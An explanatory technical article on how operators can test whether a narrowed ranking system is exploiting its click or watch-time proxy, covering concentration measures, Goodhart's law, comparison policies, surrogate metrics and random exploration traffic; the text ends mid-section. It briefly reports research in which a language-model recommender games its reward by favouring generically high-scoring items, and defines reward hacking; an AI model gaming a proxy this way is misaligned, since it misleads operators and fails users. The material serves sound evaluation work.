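# Testing whether a narrowed ranking system is exploiting its proxy: random exploration traffic, long-term holdouts and off-policy evaluation

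## Why a narrowed ranking system is hard to judge from its own data

A ranking system is software that selects and orders the few items a person will see from a large stock. Such systems fill social media feeds, video and music services, online shops and news sites. Their operators usually want something slow or difficult to measure, such as users who are satisfied and still there next year, so they train the system on a proxy that arrives within seconds, such as clicks, likes or minutes watched. Over time the system may come to show fewer items, or the same few sources and styles. This may be because people like those items best, or only because those items score best on the proxy. The operator's routine figures look much the same in both cases, so a deliberate test is needed to distinguish them.

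### From a stock of items to a screen

Most large ranking systems work in stages. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one used by a short-video platform with billions of users. Retrieval programs select hundreds of candidates from a corpus of billions. A ranking model then scores and sorts them, and a packing step arranges the final list for variety and business goals. The operator logs whether the user watches, skips or likes each video, and engineers retrain the model on the log.

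In the code that the social network X has published for its For You feed, a neural network predicts the probabilities that a user will engage with a post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those predictions. PPC Land (2026), a trade outlet, dates the release to January 20, 2026.

A ranking system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose what to show a given user in a given context. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that engineers train the policy to increase, such as clicks or watch time. It stands in for the *target outcome*, which is what the operator or the user wants, such as satisfaction or continued use. *Narrowing* means that a growing share of exposure goes to fewer items, sources or styles. *Proxy exploitation* means raising the proxy in ways that leave the target outcome unchanged or make it worse.

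People can respond only to what they see, so each version of the model learns from responses to items the previous version selected. Items that score well collect responses, which give the next model more evidence about them, while items the model passes over collect none. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated this feedback loop in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*. Language models played 5,000 users choosing office products and 20,000 choosing toys, and the researchers retrained each recommender on the picks after each of 15 cycles. Two recommenders that generate items as sequences of codes generally kept each user's exposure broader than two conventional ones did. All four started from the same simulated population, which suggests that the difference came from the recommenders rather than from users' tastes. But the simulated users had to pick one item from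 every list, so the study could not show whether users would get bored and leave, which is the response an operator would most want to know about.

### Measuring narrowing

Two simple measures capture much of how narrow a ranking system has become. The exposure share of the top 1% is the fraction of all impressions (single showings of an item) that goes to the most-shown 1% of items. Entropy measures how evenly impressions are spread across all items. If p(i) is item i's share of impressions, entropy is −Σ p(i) log p(i), which is zero when one item takes every impression and log n when n items share them equally. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that some published uses leave the base of the logarithm unclear. Dividing by log n removes that problem and puts the measure on a scale from 0 to 1.

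Take an invented service with 100 items and 10,000 impressions a month:

| Month | How the impressions fall | Share of the top 1% | Entropy ÷ log 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 for every item | 1% | 1.00 |
| April | 2,080 for one item, 80 for each of the other 99 | 20.8% | 0.90 |
| July | 2,080 for one item, 880 for each of nine others, none for the remaining 90 | 20.8% | 0.49 |

For April, in natural logarithms, the leading item contributes −0.208 × ln 0.208 = 0.33 to the entropy and the other 99 together contribute 3.82. The sum is 4.15, and dividing by ln 100 = 4.61 gives a normalized entropy of 0.90. Between April and July, the top share stays the same while nine-tenths of the items stop being shown, and only entropy reflects that change.

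Measures of concentration can move in opposite directions on real data too. *Sensory-Aware Sequential Recommendation via Review-Distilled Representations* (2026) reports the effect of a new reranking method in 20 test settings. One of its measures is the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when all items get equal exposure, to nearly 1, when one item gets all of it. The average Gini coefficient rose from 0.78 to 0.81, but the share of exposure going to the most popular 1% of items fell from 26% to 25% because the method shifted exposure toward the middle of the popularity range.

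The amount of data also matters. Category entropies are comparable only at equal counts, because a handful of clicks cannot cover many categories. In the logs of a news recommender, *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) found a category entropy of 0.84 for what the system recommended and 0.54 for what people clicked. That gap looks like users choosing a narrower range of news than they were offered, but people click far less than they see. When the auditors randomly cut each user's exposures down to that user's number of clicks, the gap among users with at least ten clicks shrank to 0.01.

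Narrowing for one user also differs from narrowing across a platform. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated feedback loops on retail and music data and found that heavier use of recommendations could make each person's consumption more varied while total demand, in many cases, became concentrated on popular items. A dashboard that tracks only variety per user would miss this concentration.

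### Four histories behind one log

Suppose the July row came from a real product whose click rate had risen since January. Quite different histories could have produced these numbers.

The ten surviving items may be the best ones, since items differ in appeal and a good policy should produce some inequality. *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* (2014) estimated how much inequality in votes comes from appeal alone, using experiments that showed people stories in random order. Ordering stories by recent activity made votes only slightly more unequal than that baseline, while a fixed order or ordering by popularity made them much more unequal. A concentration figure is hard to interpret without such a baseline. A 2023 study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found an average Gini coefficient of 0.72 for the tweets that participants' friends published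 and 0.83 for those that Twitter showed. The recommender clearly added concentration, but exposure counts don't show whether readers were better off for it.

Proxy exploitation can also make recommendations less varied while accuracy stays almost the same. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to demonstrating this experimentally in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*. They trained a language model to recommend beauty products, rewarding it with the scores an older recommender gave its suggestions. Across 15,750 test users, the number of different items ranked first fell from 1,317 to 837. Accuracy, the share of users whose actual next item appeared in the top ten, fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%.

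The researchers then split the score into the item's average across all users and the remainder that depends on the particular user. Training on the average alone put 32 different items in first place, compared with 1,830 when training on the remainder alone. An item with a high average earns a good reward whoever receives it, so the model could easily raise its score without tailoring its ranking to the user. The older recommender put 3,407 different items first when it ranked the catalogue directly, so its scores still held unused information about individual taste. The overall accuracy figure also didn't show that accuracy fell among users whose next item was moderately popular, by between 9% and 56% across the four settings the researchers tried. They ran all these tests offline on old Amazon data and didn't measure user satisfaction.

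Or the system may know too little about the other ninety items, because it stopped showing them or never began. This problem most obviously affects new items. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) describes a live comment ranker that starts from a language model's guess about which comments will do well. Both versions that used such guesses showed fewer different comments, and concentrated impressions on a smaller set, than a version that began by treating all comments alike. The guesses may have been good, but if a bad guess kept a comment from getting any impressions, the system would receive no responses that could correct it.

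Finally, the alternatives may no longer exist, because creators who find no audience have little reason to continue. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *“Rich-Get-Richer”?*, found median earnings lower and earnings more concentrated among top earners on Instagram and YouTube, where recommendation is powerful, than on Twitter and Patreon. A comparison between platforms cannot show that anyone quit for this reason. In an experiment, Su and colleagues reserved slots for new and little-seen videos, and creators in that arm went on to make more videos that found an audience. If supply has shrunk, the top ten items could be the best available, and users could still be worse off than if the system had sustained a wider supply.

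These histories can overlap, and the ordinary log is consistent with all of them. It records what the system showed and how people responded. The July log has no rows for ninety of the hundred items. For an item with a few dozen rows, the responses come from users the policy selected as likely to respond, so its click rate doesn't indicate how other users would have responded. The ten leaders can have a high click rate whichever history is true.

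The dashboard seldom helps, because its main metric is often the proxy. Schultzberg describes this problem at Spotify in *When Proxy Metrics Break*. The target outcome there is often long-term retention, and a user's "like" on a song can serve as an early sign of it. He has seen teams ship changes that raised a proxy by 20%, a clear win in the experiment, but barely moved the long-term metric. Metrics that look long-term can have the same problem. Models of customer lifetime value, for example, are forecasts built from short-term signals. If likes weigh heavily in the forecast, a bigger like button also raises predicted lifetime value.

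### What hard selection does to a proxy

Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, says that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Even if the operator checked the proxy beforehand and found that it tracked the target outcome well, it may stop doing so once the system is optimized for it.

Let an item's proxy score be M = G + D, where G is its value on the target outcome, D is the discrepancy, and each is measured from its average. If G and D are independent, follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions and vary equally, an item with a high M most likely has both an above-average G and an above-average D. Among items with a proxy score of 3, for example, G and D both average 1.5. Keeping only high-scoring items therefore also selects for the discrepancy, and the higher the cutoff, the larger the average discrepancy among the items kept.

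Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give the general formula for normal distributions. Let a be the variance of the target, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance, which is negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. As selection tightens, the target accounts for a fraction (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) of the proxy score. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, the fraction is 0.8, so most of a high score reflects the target. With b = 4, it drops to 0.2. Their result assumes that the target varies more than the discrepancy, which guarantees a positive fraction. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so each extra point of proxy comes with a loss of a quarter point on the target. Clickbait would behave like this if the headlines that draw the most unearned clicks belong to the worst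 articles.

With normal distributions, a proxy that helps on average also helps at the top, and a check on ordinary items would reveal a harmful one. This may not hold for heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyzed a target confined between 0 and 1 and an independent discrepancy that follows a power law, a standard heavy-tailed form. As selection on the proxy tightens, the average target first rises, then falls sharply back toward what random selection would give, because an extreme score is far more likely to come from a single huge discrepancy than from a good item.

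Their figures show that a high overall correlation between proxy and target doesn't guarantee that the proxy stays useful under strict selection. At a correlation of 0.99, if the discrepancy between the two is normally distributed, their formula implies that the proxy stays informative until selection reaches roughly one item in fifty billion. If the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, their rule of thumb sets the limit at the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A video platform that picks a few clips out of billions selects far more strictly than the top 1%. The rule is rough, however. If the target is also heavy-tailed, harm starts only at much stricter selection, and if the target's tail is the heavier one, the proxy remains an excellent guide.

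The damage can be even worse when the discrepancy depends on the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy averages zero for every value of the target, but has its heaviest tail where the target is lowest. As selection gets stronger, the expected target falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi found a case in which the target collapses faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter, so tail weight alone does not predict the damage.

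In a recommender, some of this dependence may come from the system's own effect on people. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes drift toward whatever the system has shown, and a proxy that underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate settings of the algorithm, the proxy and the target had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored best on the proxy scored 986 on the target, compared with an attainable 56,539. They present this as an illustration and do not claim that deployed systems behave this way.

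There is little evidence on tails in real systems. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the tails of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This result does not carry over to clicks and watch time, which are different quantities.

To judge how a narrowed policy is doing, an operator therefore needs evidence that the policy's own choices cannot supply. A random slice is a small share of traffic in which the system picks some or all outputs at random with known probabilities, so that neglected items also get responses. A long-term holdout is a randomly assigned group of users who go without a change for months or years while everyone else receives it. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a different policy would have performed by reweighting data logged under the current one.

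## Choosing the comparison and the outcomes

Random slices, long-term holdouts and off-policy evaluation all compare the deployed policy with another way of choosing what to show. Before collecting data, an operator has to decide which *comparison policy* to use and which outcomes to measure. A poor choice of either can make a system that exploits its proxy look successful.

### Two differences

The test consists of two subtractions:

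- Proxy difference = average proxy under the deployed policy − average proxy under the comparison policy
- Target difference = average target outcome under the deployed policy − average target outcome under the comparison policy

If the deployed policy has found items that people value more, it should do better than the comparison on both the proxy and the target outcome. If it is exploiting the proxy, the proxy should improve without a matching gain on the target outcome.

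*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalizes this idea for reward hacking, the term for proxy exploitation in reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding its actions). The comparison is a base policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic among human drivers. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. When the researchers trained the cars to maximize speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy.

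Requiring the proxy to correlate with the target at the outset excludes proxies that were never related to the target, where a poor result shows only that someone chose a bad proxy. With the base policy as the threshold, a mediocre result counts as hacking only if it is worse than the base policy's result. Proxy exploitation is a slightly broader term because it doesn't require the target outcome to fall.

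An operator can't avoid the test by picking a safe proxy in advance. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. It shows that when the system may adopt any policy, a proxy meets this standard only if it is a rescaled copy of the true reward or if one of the two rewards is constant. A metric that worked well in past launches therefore still needs checking against the current policy.

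The operator should define "matching" as a number before seeing the results. Suppose that in a company's past ranking experiments, each 1% increase in watch time came with 0.1% more users still active after 60 days. A new policy that raises watch time by 5% should then increase the number of active users by about 0.5%. If the test estimates a gain of 0.1%, with a confidence interval from −0.1% to 0.3%, the policy has fallen short of the expected gain. If the interval runs from −0.6% to 0.8%, the same estimate is compatible with both the full expected gain and a loss, so the test is inconclusive.

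### What to compare with

Suppose the invented service that narrowed to ten items by July now tests its July policy against four alternatives, each on its own randomly assigned group of users:

| Policy | Clicks per 100 impressions | Users active after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random over all 100 items | 2.0 | 50% |
| Newest items first | 4.0 | 58% |
| Random within the model's top 20 | 6.8 | 63% |
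| July policy, no item above 5% of exposure | 7.2 | 64% |
| July policy | 8.0 | 62% |

The July policy gains 6 clicks per 100 impressions and 12 percentage points of active users over uniform random choice. Compared with the capped version of itself, it gains 0.8 clicks per 100 impressions but loses 2 percentage points of active users. The policy is therefore far better than chance, but the extra concentration that the cap would remove has raised clicks and lowered retention.

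Beating uniform random choice is easy, so it proves little. Most items in a large catalogue suit any one person badly, so even a crude popularity count will do better than chance. In the rise-and-fall pattern that El-Mhamdi and Hoang derived, a policy well past the peak can still beat random selection.

A simulation by Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, shows how comparing a policy with random choice can make its gain look like a benefit of personalization when it isn't. The policy chose one of five messages for each user, but the researchers designed the data so that tailoring the choice to the user brought no benefit. The policy still beat random choice by 11.6%. The whole gain came from avoiding messages that were worse for everybody, and it vanished when the researchers compared the policy with sending everyone the single best message.

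The relevant comparison for detecting exploitation is between items the policy barely favors and items it barely passes over. The economist Gary Becker proposed this approach in 1957 as a test for discrimination. If an employer holds one group to a higher standard, the people barely hired from that group should turn out better than those barely hired from the other. Averages over everyone hired can hide the bias because they include candidates any employer would have chosen.

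*An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) adapts the idea to rankings by comparing neighbors in the list. The comparison is imperfect because the ranker may strictly prefer the higher of two neighbors, and the difference in value between them can mask a small bias. This difference shrinks as the number of candidates grows. If candidates' values are spread at random between 0 and 1, neighbors differ by 0.1 on average with nine candidates and by 0.001 with 999. *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (2023) instead matches items whose scores differ by less than a small threshold, assuming that a ranker is close to indifferent between items with nearly equal scores.

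An operator worried about narrowing can use the same logic by pairing items in the dominant style with items in a neglected style that have nearly the same predicted click rate, then choosing between them at random for the same position on the screen. If the neglected items do better on the target, the proxy overrates the dominant style.

Choosing at random within the model's top k items is a simple way to create many such comparisons. It avoids showing users the worst items, but it gives no information about items outside the top k. With k = 10, the July service would only reshuffle its ten surviving items and leave the other ninety untested. To be useful, k has to be larger than the number of items the policy has narrowed to. Even a larger k will exclude items that score low only because the model has no data about them.

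An older or plainer ranking, such as newest first, doesn't depend on the current model's scores. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) used a newest-first ranking to audit Twitter in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed, then asked the user about both sets of tweets in random order.

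Twitter's own randomized experiments had already shown that the engagement ranking increased time spent on the platform. In the audit, users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and left users feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. For political tweets, the ranking seems to have improved the proxy without giving people more of what they say they want, although the evidence for these two effects comes from different experiments. The audit describes the ranking of early 2023, but X's 2026 code still relies on predicted engagement.

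A newest-first baseline differs from the deployed ranking in too many ways for a comparison to show what caused a difference in results. The engagement ranking may have selected angrier tweets because they provoke quick reactions, or because users would pick such tweets if they could choose individual tweets, not just which accounts to follow. Milli and colleagues therefore assembled a third timeline from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement timeline, but possibly more content that agreed with the user's views.

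The most direct way to test the effect of narrowing is to compare the deployed model with the same model under a diversity constraint, such as a cap on the share of a list that may come from one style. The scores stay the same, so any difference in outcomes comes from the constraint. A mild cap mostly replaces items with others that scored almost as high, so it tests a marginal change to the ranking. But because the replacements come from the same scores, the cap cannot bring in items that the model badly underrates. A careful test would add a second comparison that can include low-scoring items, such as a plain ranking or a random slice.

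### Outcomes the system was not trained on

The target difference is informative only if the measured outcome is independent of the proxy, meaning that the training reward does not include the outcome and the outcome does not rise mechanically when the reward rises. Total viewing time fails this condition if engineers train the policy on minutes watched per video. A count of "retained users" that includes anyone who watches a few videos a day also fails if autoplay supplies the next video.

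A team's own actions can also stop a short-term metric from predicting a long-term one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, one of whom warned of "metric gaming". A company might find that engagement on day 7 of its past experiments predicted engagement on day 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, day-7 engagement will rise, but for a reason that was absent from the earlier experiments.

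An outcome that starts out independent of the proxy can also lose that independence. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) looked for behaviors on a very large recommendation platform that predicted more frequent visits five months later. They then added those behaviors to the recommender's reward, and live experiments showed improvements in long-term user experience. After that, the behaviors were part of the proxy and could no longer serve as a check on it.

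Spotify has gone further by training toward the late outcome itself. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a podcast recommender that aims for engagement over the 60 days after a recommendation and updates its forecast as each day's listening arrives. The new approach did better in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions. Sixty days of listening is probably a better goal than a click, but once a system trains on it, the operator needs some other outcome, such as surveys or cancellations, to see whether that goal is working.

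No single outcome is free of problems:

**Surveys** ask people whether they wanted what they saw. The answers depend on the wording, the timing and who replies. If one policy drives away its unhappiest users, those left to answer an in-app survey will look more satisfied. Surveying a sample of everyone originally assigned to each policy, for example by email, reduces this bias but usually gets fewer replies.

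**Return visits** are hard to fake over a long period, and companies care about them. But Xu and colleagues note that they are sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation. They also respond slowly. According to the workshop participants, a change in content ranking on social media can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. On a service with monthly renewals, little may change until people next have to decide whether to pay. People can also come back out of habit, or because they have nowhere else to go, so a return visit is imperfect evidence of satisfaction.

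**Later conversions**, such as purchases or bookings, require more commitment from the user than a click, so they are better evidence of value. However, they are rare and take longer to observe. They also need careful definition. Chen (2026) points out in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* that some familiar measures exist only for people who convert. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users under the comparison policy buy something, at an average of $50, and 150 of 1,000 under the deployed policy buy at an average of $40. The average order is 20% smaller under the deployed policy, but revenue per user is $6 rather than $5. The two groups of buyers are not comparable, because the policy affected who bought. Revenue per assigned user, counting non-buyers as zero, avoids this problem.

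Complaints and refunds can reveal harm that clicks miss. But many dissatisfied people leave without complaining, and a company can reduce complaints by hiding the complaint form. A policy that sells more will also produce more refunds, even if the refund rate stays the same, so revenue after refunds per assigned user is easier to interpret. Ratios can also mislead. Reports per like fall when likes rise, even if people report just as many items as before.

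### When a model predicts satisfaction

Platforms can survey only a small fraction of viewings. Some train a model on the survey answers to predict how everyone else would have replied, then count the positive predictions as "satisfied users". This count is only partly independent of the proxy, because the model has to predict largely from behavior.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built such a model for video recommendations on one of its platforms. The team's survey asked users to rate how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts of the same kind. It appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones the user had skipped. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the team collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and weighted them to correct for measured differences between people who replied and people who didn't.

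The answers helped predict who would return the next day. A model using past behavior and other background data was right 78% of the time, and adding the survey answer raised this to 83%. Among users with little recorded history, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%. Two other questions, whether the video had been worth the user's time and whether it matched their interests, added almost nothing. All three sound like measures of satisfaction, so an operator who picks a survey question without testing it could easily choose one that barely helps predict future use.

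The raw answers had little statistical overlap with likes, comments and other engagement signals, but that finding does not extend to the model Meta then put into its ranking system. The model estimated the chance that a user would answer "likely" or "very likely". Its inputs included the existing system's predictions of engagement, past engagement rates and signs of negative feedback. The ranking system promoted videos with a predicted chance above 0.76 and demoted those below 0.38.

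Bakhshi and colleagues tested this change in a 14-day A/B test:

| Outcome | Change, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% ± 0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% ± 1.3 |

These outcomes do not all deserve the same weight. The model's inputs included predicted likes, other engagement scores and negative feedback, so the higher like rate and the fall in negative feedback are weak evidence of an independent benefit. Sessions per user is the most independent outcome in the table, but its gain was small and the interval only just excludes zero. The researchers say that their results cover next-day returns and a two-week test, and do not establish longer-run value for users.

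If Meta had judged the new ranking by the predicted number of satisfied users, that number would almost certainly have risen, because the ranking now selected videos for high predictions. It would also have selected videos for which the model overestimated satisfaction, as happens when any proxy is optimized hard. Surveying a fresh random sample of users under each policy avoids this problem, provided that the comparison uses their actual answers.

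### The surrogate paradox

A proxy can lead to the wrong choice of policy even when it correlates strongly with the target across users, a problem statisticians call the surrogate paradox. For example, people who click more may also buy more, even though the message that attracts the most clicks leads to the fewest purchases.

Lee and colleagues at the online marketplace Thumbtack deliberately produced the paradox in a simulation. Each user received one of five messages at random. The messages' true conversion rates ran in even steps from 10% to 30%. The proxy was the user's actual conversion plus noise and a bonus that depended on the message, with the largest bonus for the worst message.

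Across individual users, the proxy and conversion had a rank correlation of +0.77, because people who converted also scored higher on the proxy. Across the averages for the five messages, the correlation was −1.0, so the proxy ranked the messages in exactly the reverse order of their conversion rates. A policy that maximized the proxy sent everyone the worst message, which converted 10% of users. Random choice would have converted 20%, and the best message 30%. When the researchers gave the largest bonus to the best message instead, the correlation across messages became +1.0 and the policy chose correctly, but the correlation across users was about the same, at +0.80, so checking only individual users would have made both proxies look acceptable.

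The paradox can also arise without a contrived bonus. In a second exercise, Lee and colleagues used public data on forest types, with the seven types as arms and a classifier's confidence as the proxy. They gave rare types extra weight in training, a common remedy for unbalanced data. At one setting, the policy that followed the proxy was 27% less accurate than always choosing the best single type, although the correlation across individual cases was still +0.32. The correlation across arms had fallen to +0.21, but it was still positive, so it wasn't a clear warning either. It turned negative only with heavier weighting, when the policy did even worse. Checking the correlation by arm is therefore better than checking it by user, but a weak positive value doesn't rule out the problem.

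Their evidence from a deployed system is much thinner. A large consumer marketplace had assigned about five push-notification messages nearly at random and recorded conversions over 30 days. A same-day reward correlated with conversion across users, but across messages the correlation was about −0.8. The confidence interval was wide because there were so few messages. If the two orderings of five messages were unrelated, a correlation of −0.8 or lower would still occur in 8 of the 120 possible orderings, or about 7% of the time. Lee and colleagues call the case an anecdote, but it was still a good reason to distrust the same-day reward, especially because measuring the reward over a longer window reversed the sign of the correlation.

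The marketplace then ran another test with five messages and continued to choose among them at random for 10% of traffic. On that traffic, a one-day reward favored messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. This fits the earlier result, but the messages performed so similarly at 25 days that their order was uncertain. The test also produced no overall business gain. The researchers didn't randomly assign some users to a policy trained on the same-day reward and others to a policy trained on the reward they recommended, which would have settled the matter.

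With only two policies, checking by arm means checking whether the average proxy and the average target differ in the same direction. With several randomly assigned policies, or several styles of item shown at random, an operator can plot the average proxy against the average target for each one. A downward slope is a warning even when every user-level correlation is positive.

An overall difference can also hide opposite effects in different groups of users. In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) split simulated A/B tests into segments and counted a proxy as failing in a segment if its effect there had the opposite sign to the overall long-term effect. The best proxies failed in 68% of segments on data from a short-video service and 13% on advertising data. Yet they gave the correct overall direction in 97% of the video tests and all of the advertising tests.

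The 68% figure probably overstates the problem. If the proxy and the long-term outcome both fell among heavy users, the proxy would be correct for that group. Amudala's method would still count this as a failure if the outcome rose overall. Noise alone also flips the sign in about half of the segments where there is no real effect, and he did not correct for testing many segments. The basic concern is still reasonable, because more watch time could mean growing interest among new users and fatigue among heavy ones. A better check is to calculate the differences in the proxy and the long-term outcome within the same segment, using a few segments chosen in advance.

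### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Target outcomes often take months to arrive, so analysts may predict them using a *surrogate index*. They use historical data to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from several early measurements, called surrogates. They then apply the model to every user in a new experiment and compare the average predictions in the two groups.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the two assumptions this depends on. Surrogacy requires that, once the early measurements are known, the treatment provides no further information about the late outcome. Comparability requires the relationship between the early measurements and the late outcome to be the same in the historical data and the new experiment.

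Proxy exploitation violates surrogacy almost by definition. Suppose that in past data, 60% of users with five clicks a week were still active after 60 days, compared with 70% of those with ten. A new policy raises everyone from five clicks to ten by showing more misleading headlines. An index built on clicks predicts a gain of 10 percentage points, whatever happens to retention. An operator who used this index as the target outcome would be comparing the proxy with a rescaled version of itself.

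The index can also fail when the early measurement carries the whole effect of the treatment. Chen gives a small example. Let T be 1 for users who get the new policy and 0 for everyone else, and let U be a hidden trait, such as free time. Early engagement is S = T + U, and the late outcome is Y = S + U. In historical data without the new policy, S equals U and Y equals 2U, so a model learns that Y = 2S. The new policy raises S by 1, so the index predicts that Y will rise by 2. The true increase is only 1, because half of the historical relationship between S and Y came from U, which the policy doesn't change.

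The workshop participants whose views Sigerson and colleagues report expect this sort of bias on real platforms, since people with more free time tend to be more active both now and later. In a 21-month experiment on audio advertising at Pandora, methods using observational data often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign. The participants preferred to learn the relationship from past experiments, where random assignment removes the influence of hidden traits, but few companies have enough long experiments to do this well. Simply regressing late effects on early effects doesn't solve the problem either, because both estimates come from the same users. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic people, its early and late figures will both be high, even if the treatment did nothing.

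A badly biased index can also look very precise. Chen tested several methods on a public email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, hiding most of the final outcomes and trying to recover the true effect. The surrogate index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value only 7.2% of the time. A diagnostic test for such errors flagged a problem in only 11% of random splits of the data, though it did detect the violation in a larger advertising dataset with 14 million users. Passing the diagnostic in a modest experiment is therefore weak evidence that the index is safe.

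Chen recommends a method called PPI++ when some of the late outcomes have already arrived. It predicts the outcome for everyone, measures how wrong the predictions were for users whose outcomes are known, and uses that error to correct the estimate. The users with known outcomes have to be a random subset, which is doubtful when they are the ones who joined the experiment earliest, because later users may differ. The method also needs enough positive cases. With rare conversions and 30,000 users, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time.

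The simplest alternative is an *autosurrogate*, which uses the early effect on a metric to estimate the later effect on the same metric, sometimes after multiplying by a conversion factor. For example, it might use the effect on daily visits in the first two weeks to estimate the effect after six months. The workshop participants broadly agreed that this is often hard to improve on. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched decisions at two months in 95% of 200 tests. However, matching a launch decision is easier than accurately estimating the size of an effect, and most of these tests were probably not designed to detect whether a ranking system was exploiting a proxy it had optimized for years.

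Autosurrogates have limits. A three-week experiment has no early version of monthly active users, and travel bookings are so infrequent that the first week may contain hardly any. Early revenue can mislead when a company can raise it at the expense of engagement. Past experience is also a poor guide to a new product or a radical change. In these cases, participants were more open to an index that combines several measurements. They still preferred simple indices, because decision-makers want to know why a number moved and often can't learn that from a complicated model.

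An autosurrogate has another advantage in a test of proxy exploitation. If the policy was trained on clicks, early return visits remain reasonably independent of the proxy, while an index that includes clicks does not. But both measures still need outside evidence that their forecasts hold for this kind of change. The workshop participants agreed that validating a surrogate requires at least some long-run experiments, and that those experiments should resemble the change in question. A surrogate that works for changes to notifications could be badly wrong about changes to ranking.

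## Setting up a slice of random traffic

A common way to create a random slice is the *epsilon-greedy* rule. The system usually shows the item its model ranks highest, but for a small fraction ε (epsilon) of decisions, it shows an eligible item chosen at random.

### The epsilon-greedy rule

If n items are eligible and each has the same chance in the draw, the probabilities are:

- The model's top choice: 1 − ε + ε/n
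- Each other eligible item: ε/n

The top choice gets the extra ε/n because the random draw can also land on it. Suppose the invented service that had narrowed to ten of its 100 items by July sets ε to 5%. On any request, its top choice has a propensity of 0.9505 and every other item 0.0005. With 10,000 impressions a month, each of the 90 missing items would appear about five times, too few to judge any one of them, but as a group they would collect about 450 impressions.

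Some versions exclude the top choice from the random draw. *Deep Bayesian Bandits* (Guo, Ktena and colleagues, 2020) describes one. The top choice then has probability 1 − ε, and each other item has probability ε/(n − 1). With 100 items the difference is trivial. With two items and ε = 10%, the second item has a 5% chance of being shown if the draw includes the top choice and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so an analyst who assumes the wrong version will get that probability wrong by a factor of two.

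The right ε depends partly on how bad the random items are. The news site MSN used ε = 33% on its homepage, according to *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016). Editors had already chosen the few dozen articles in the pool, so even a random pick was reasonable.

### Which items can enter the draw

The eligible set should contain every item the service could properly show this person at this moment. The operator should apply rules about law, safety, age and availability before the draw, because it would never want to serve the items they exclude. It should not filter on predicted clicks at that stage, since that filter is part of what the slice should test.

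*Online Models for Content Optimization*, by Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, describes an early Yahoo system in which editors defined the eligible set. The system filled a homepage panel from a pool of 16 live articles. A separate group of visitors, the "random bucket", saw these articles in rotation, one per visit.

Giving every item an equal chance is harder to justify in a large catalogue. Hong and Boz (2016), in *An Unbiased Data Collection and Content Exploitation/Exploration Strategy for Personalization*, rejected it for Yahoo's French homepage because a random item from a large pool would rarely interest the person who saw it. From June 2014, they showed 5% of traffic randomly drawn items, favoring those with higher click rates. This raised engagement and spread views more evenly than the bucket's previous policy of showing the newest items first, but it gave the fewest impressions to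 items that scored worst on the proxy, which probably include any that the proxy underrates.

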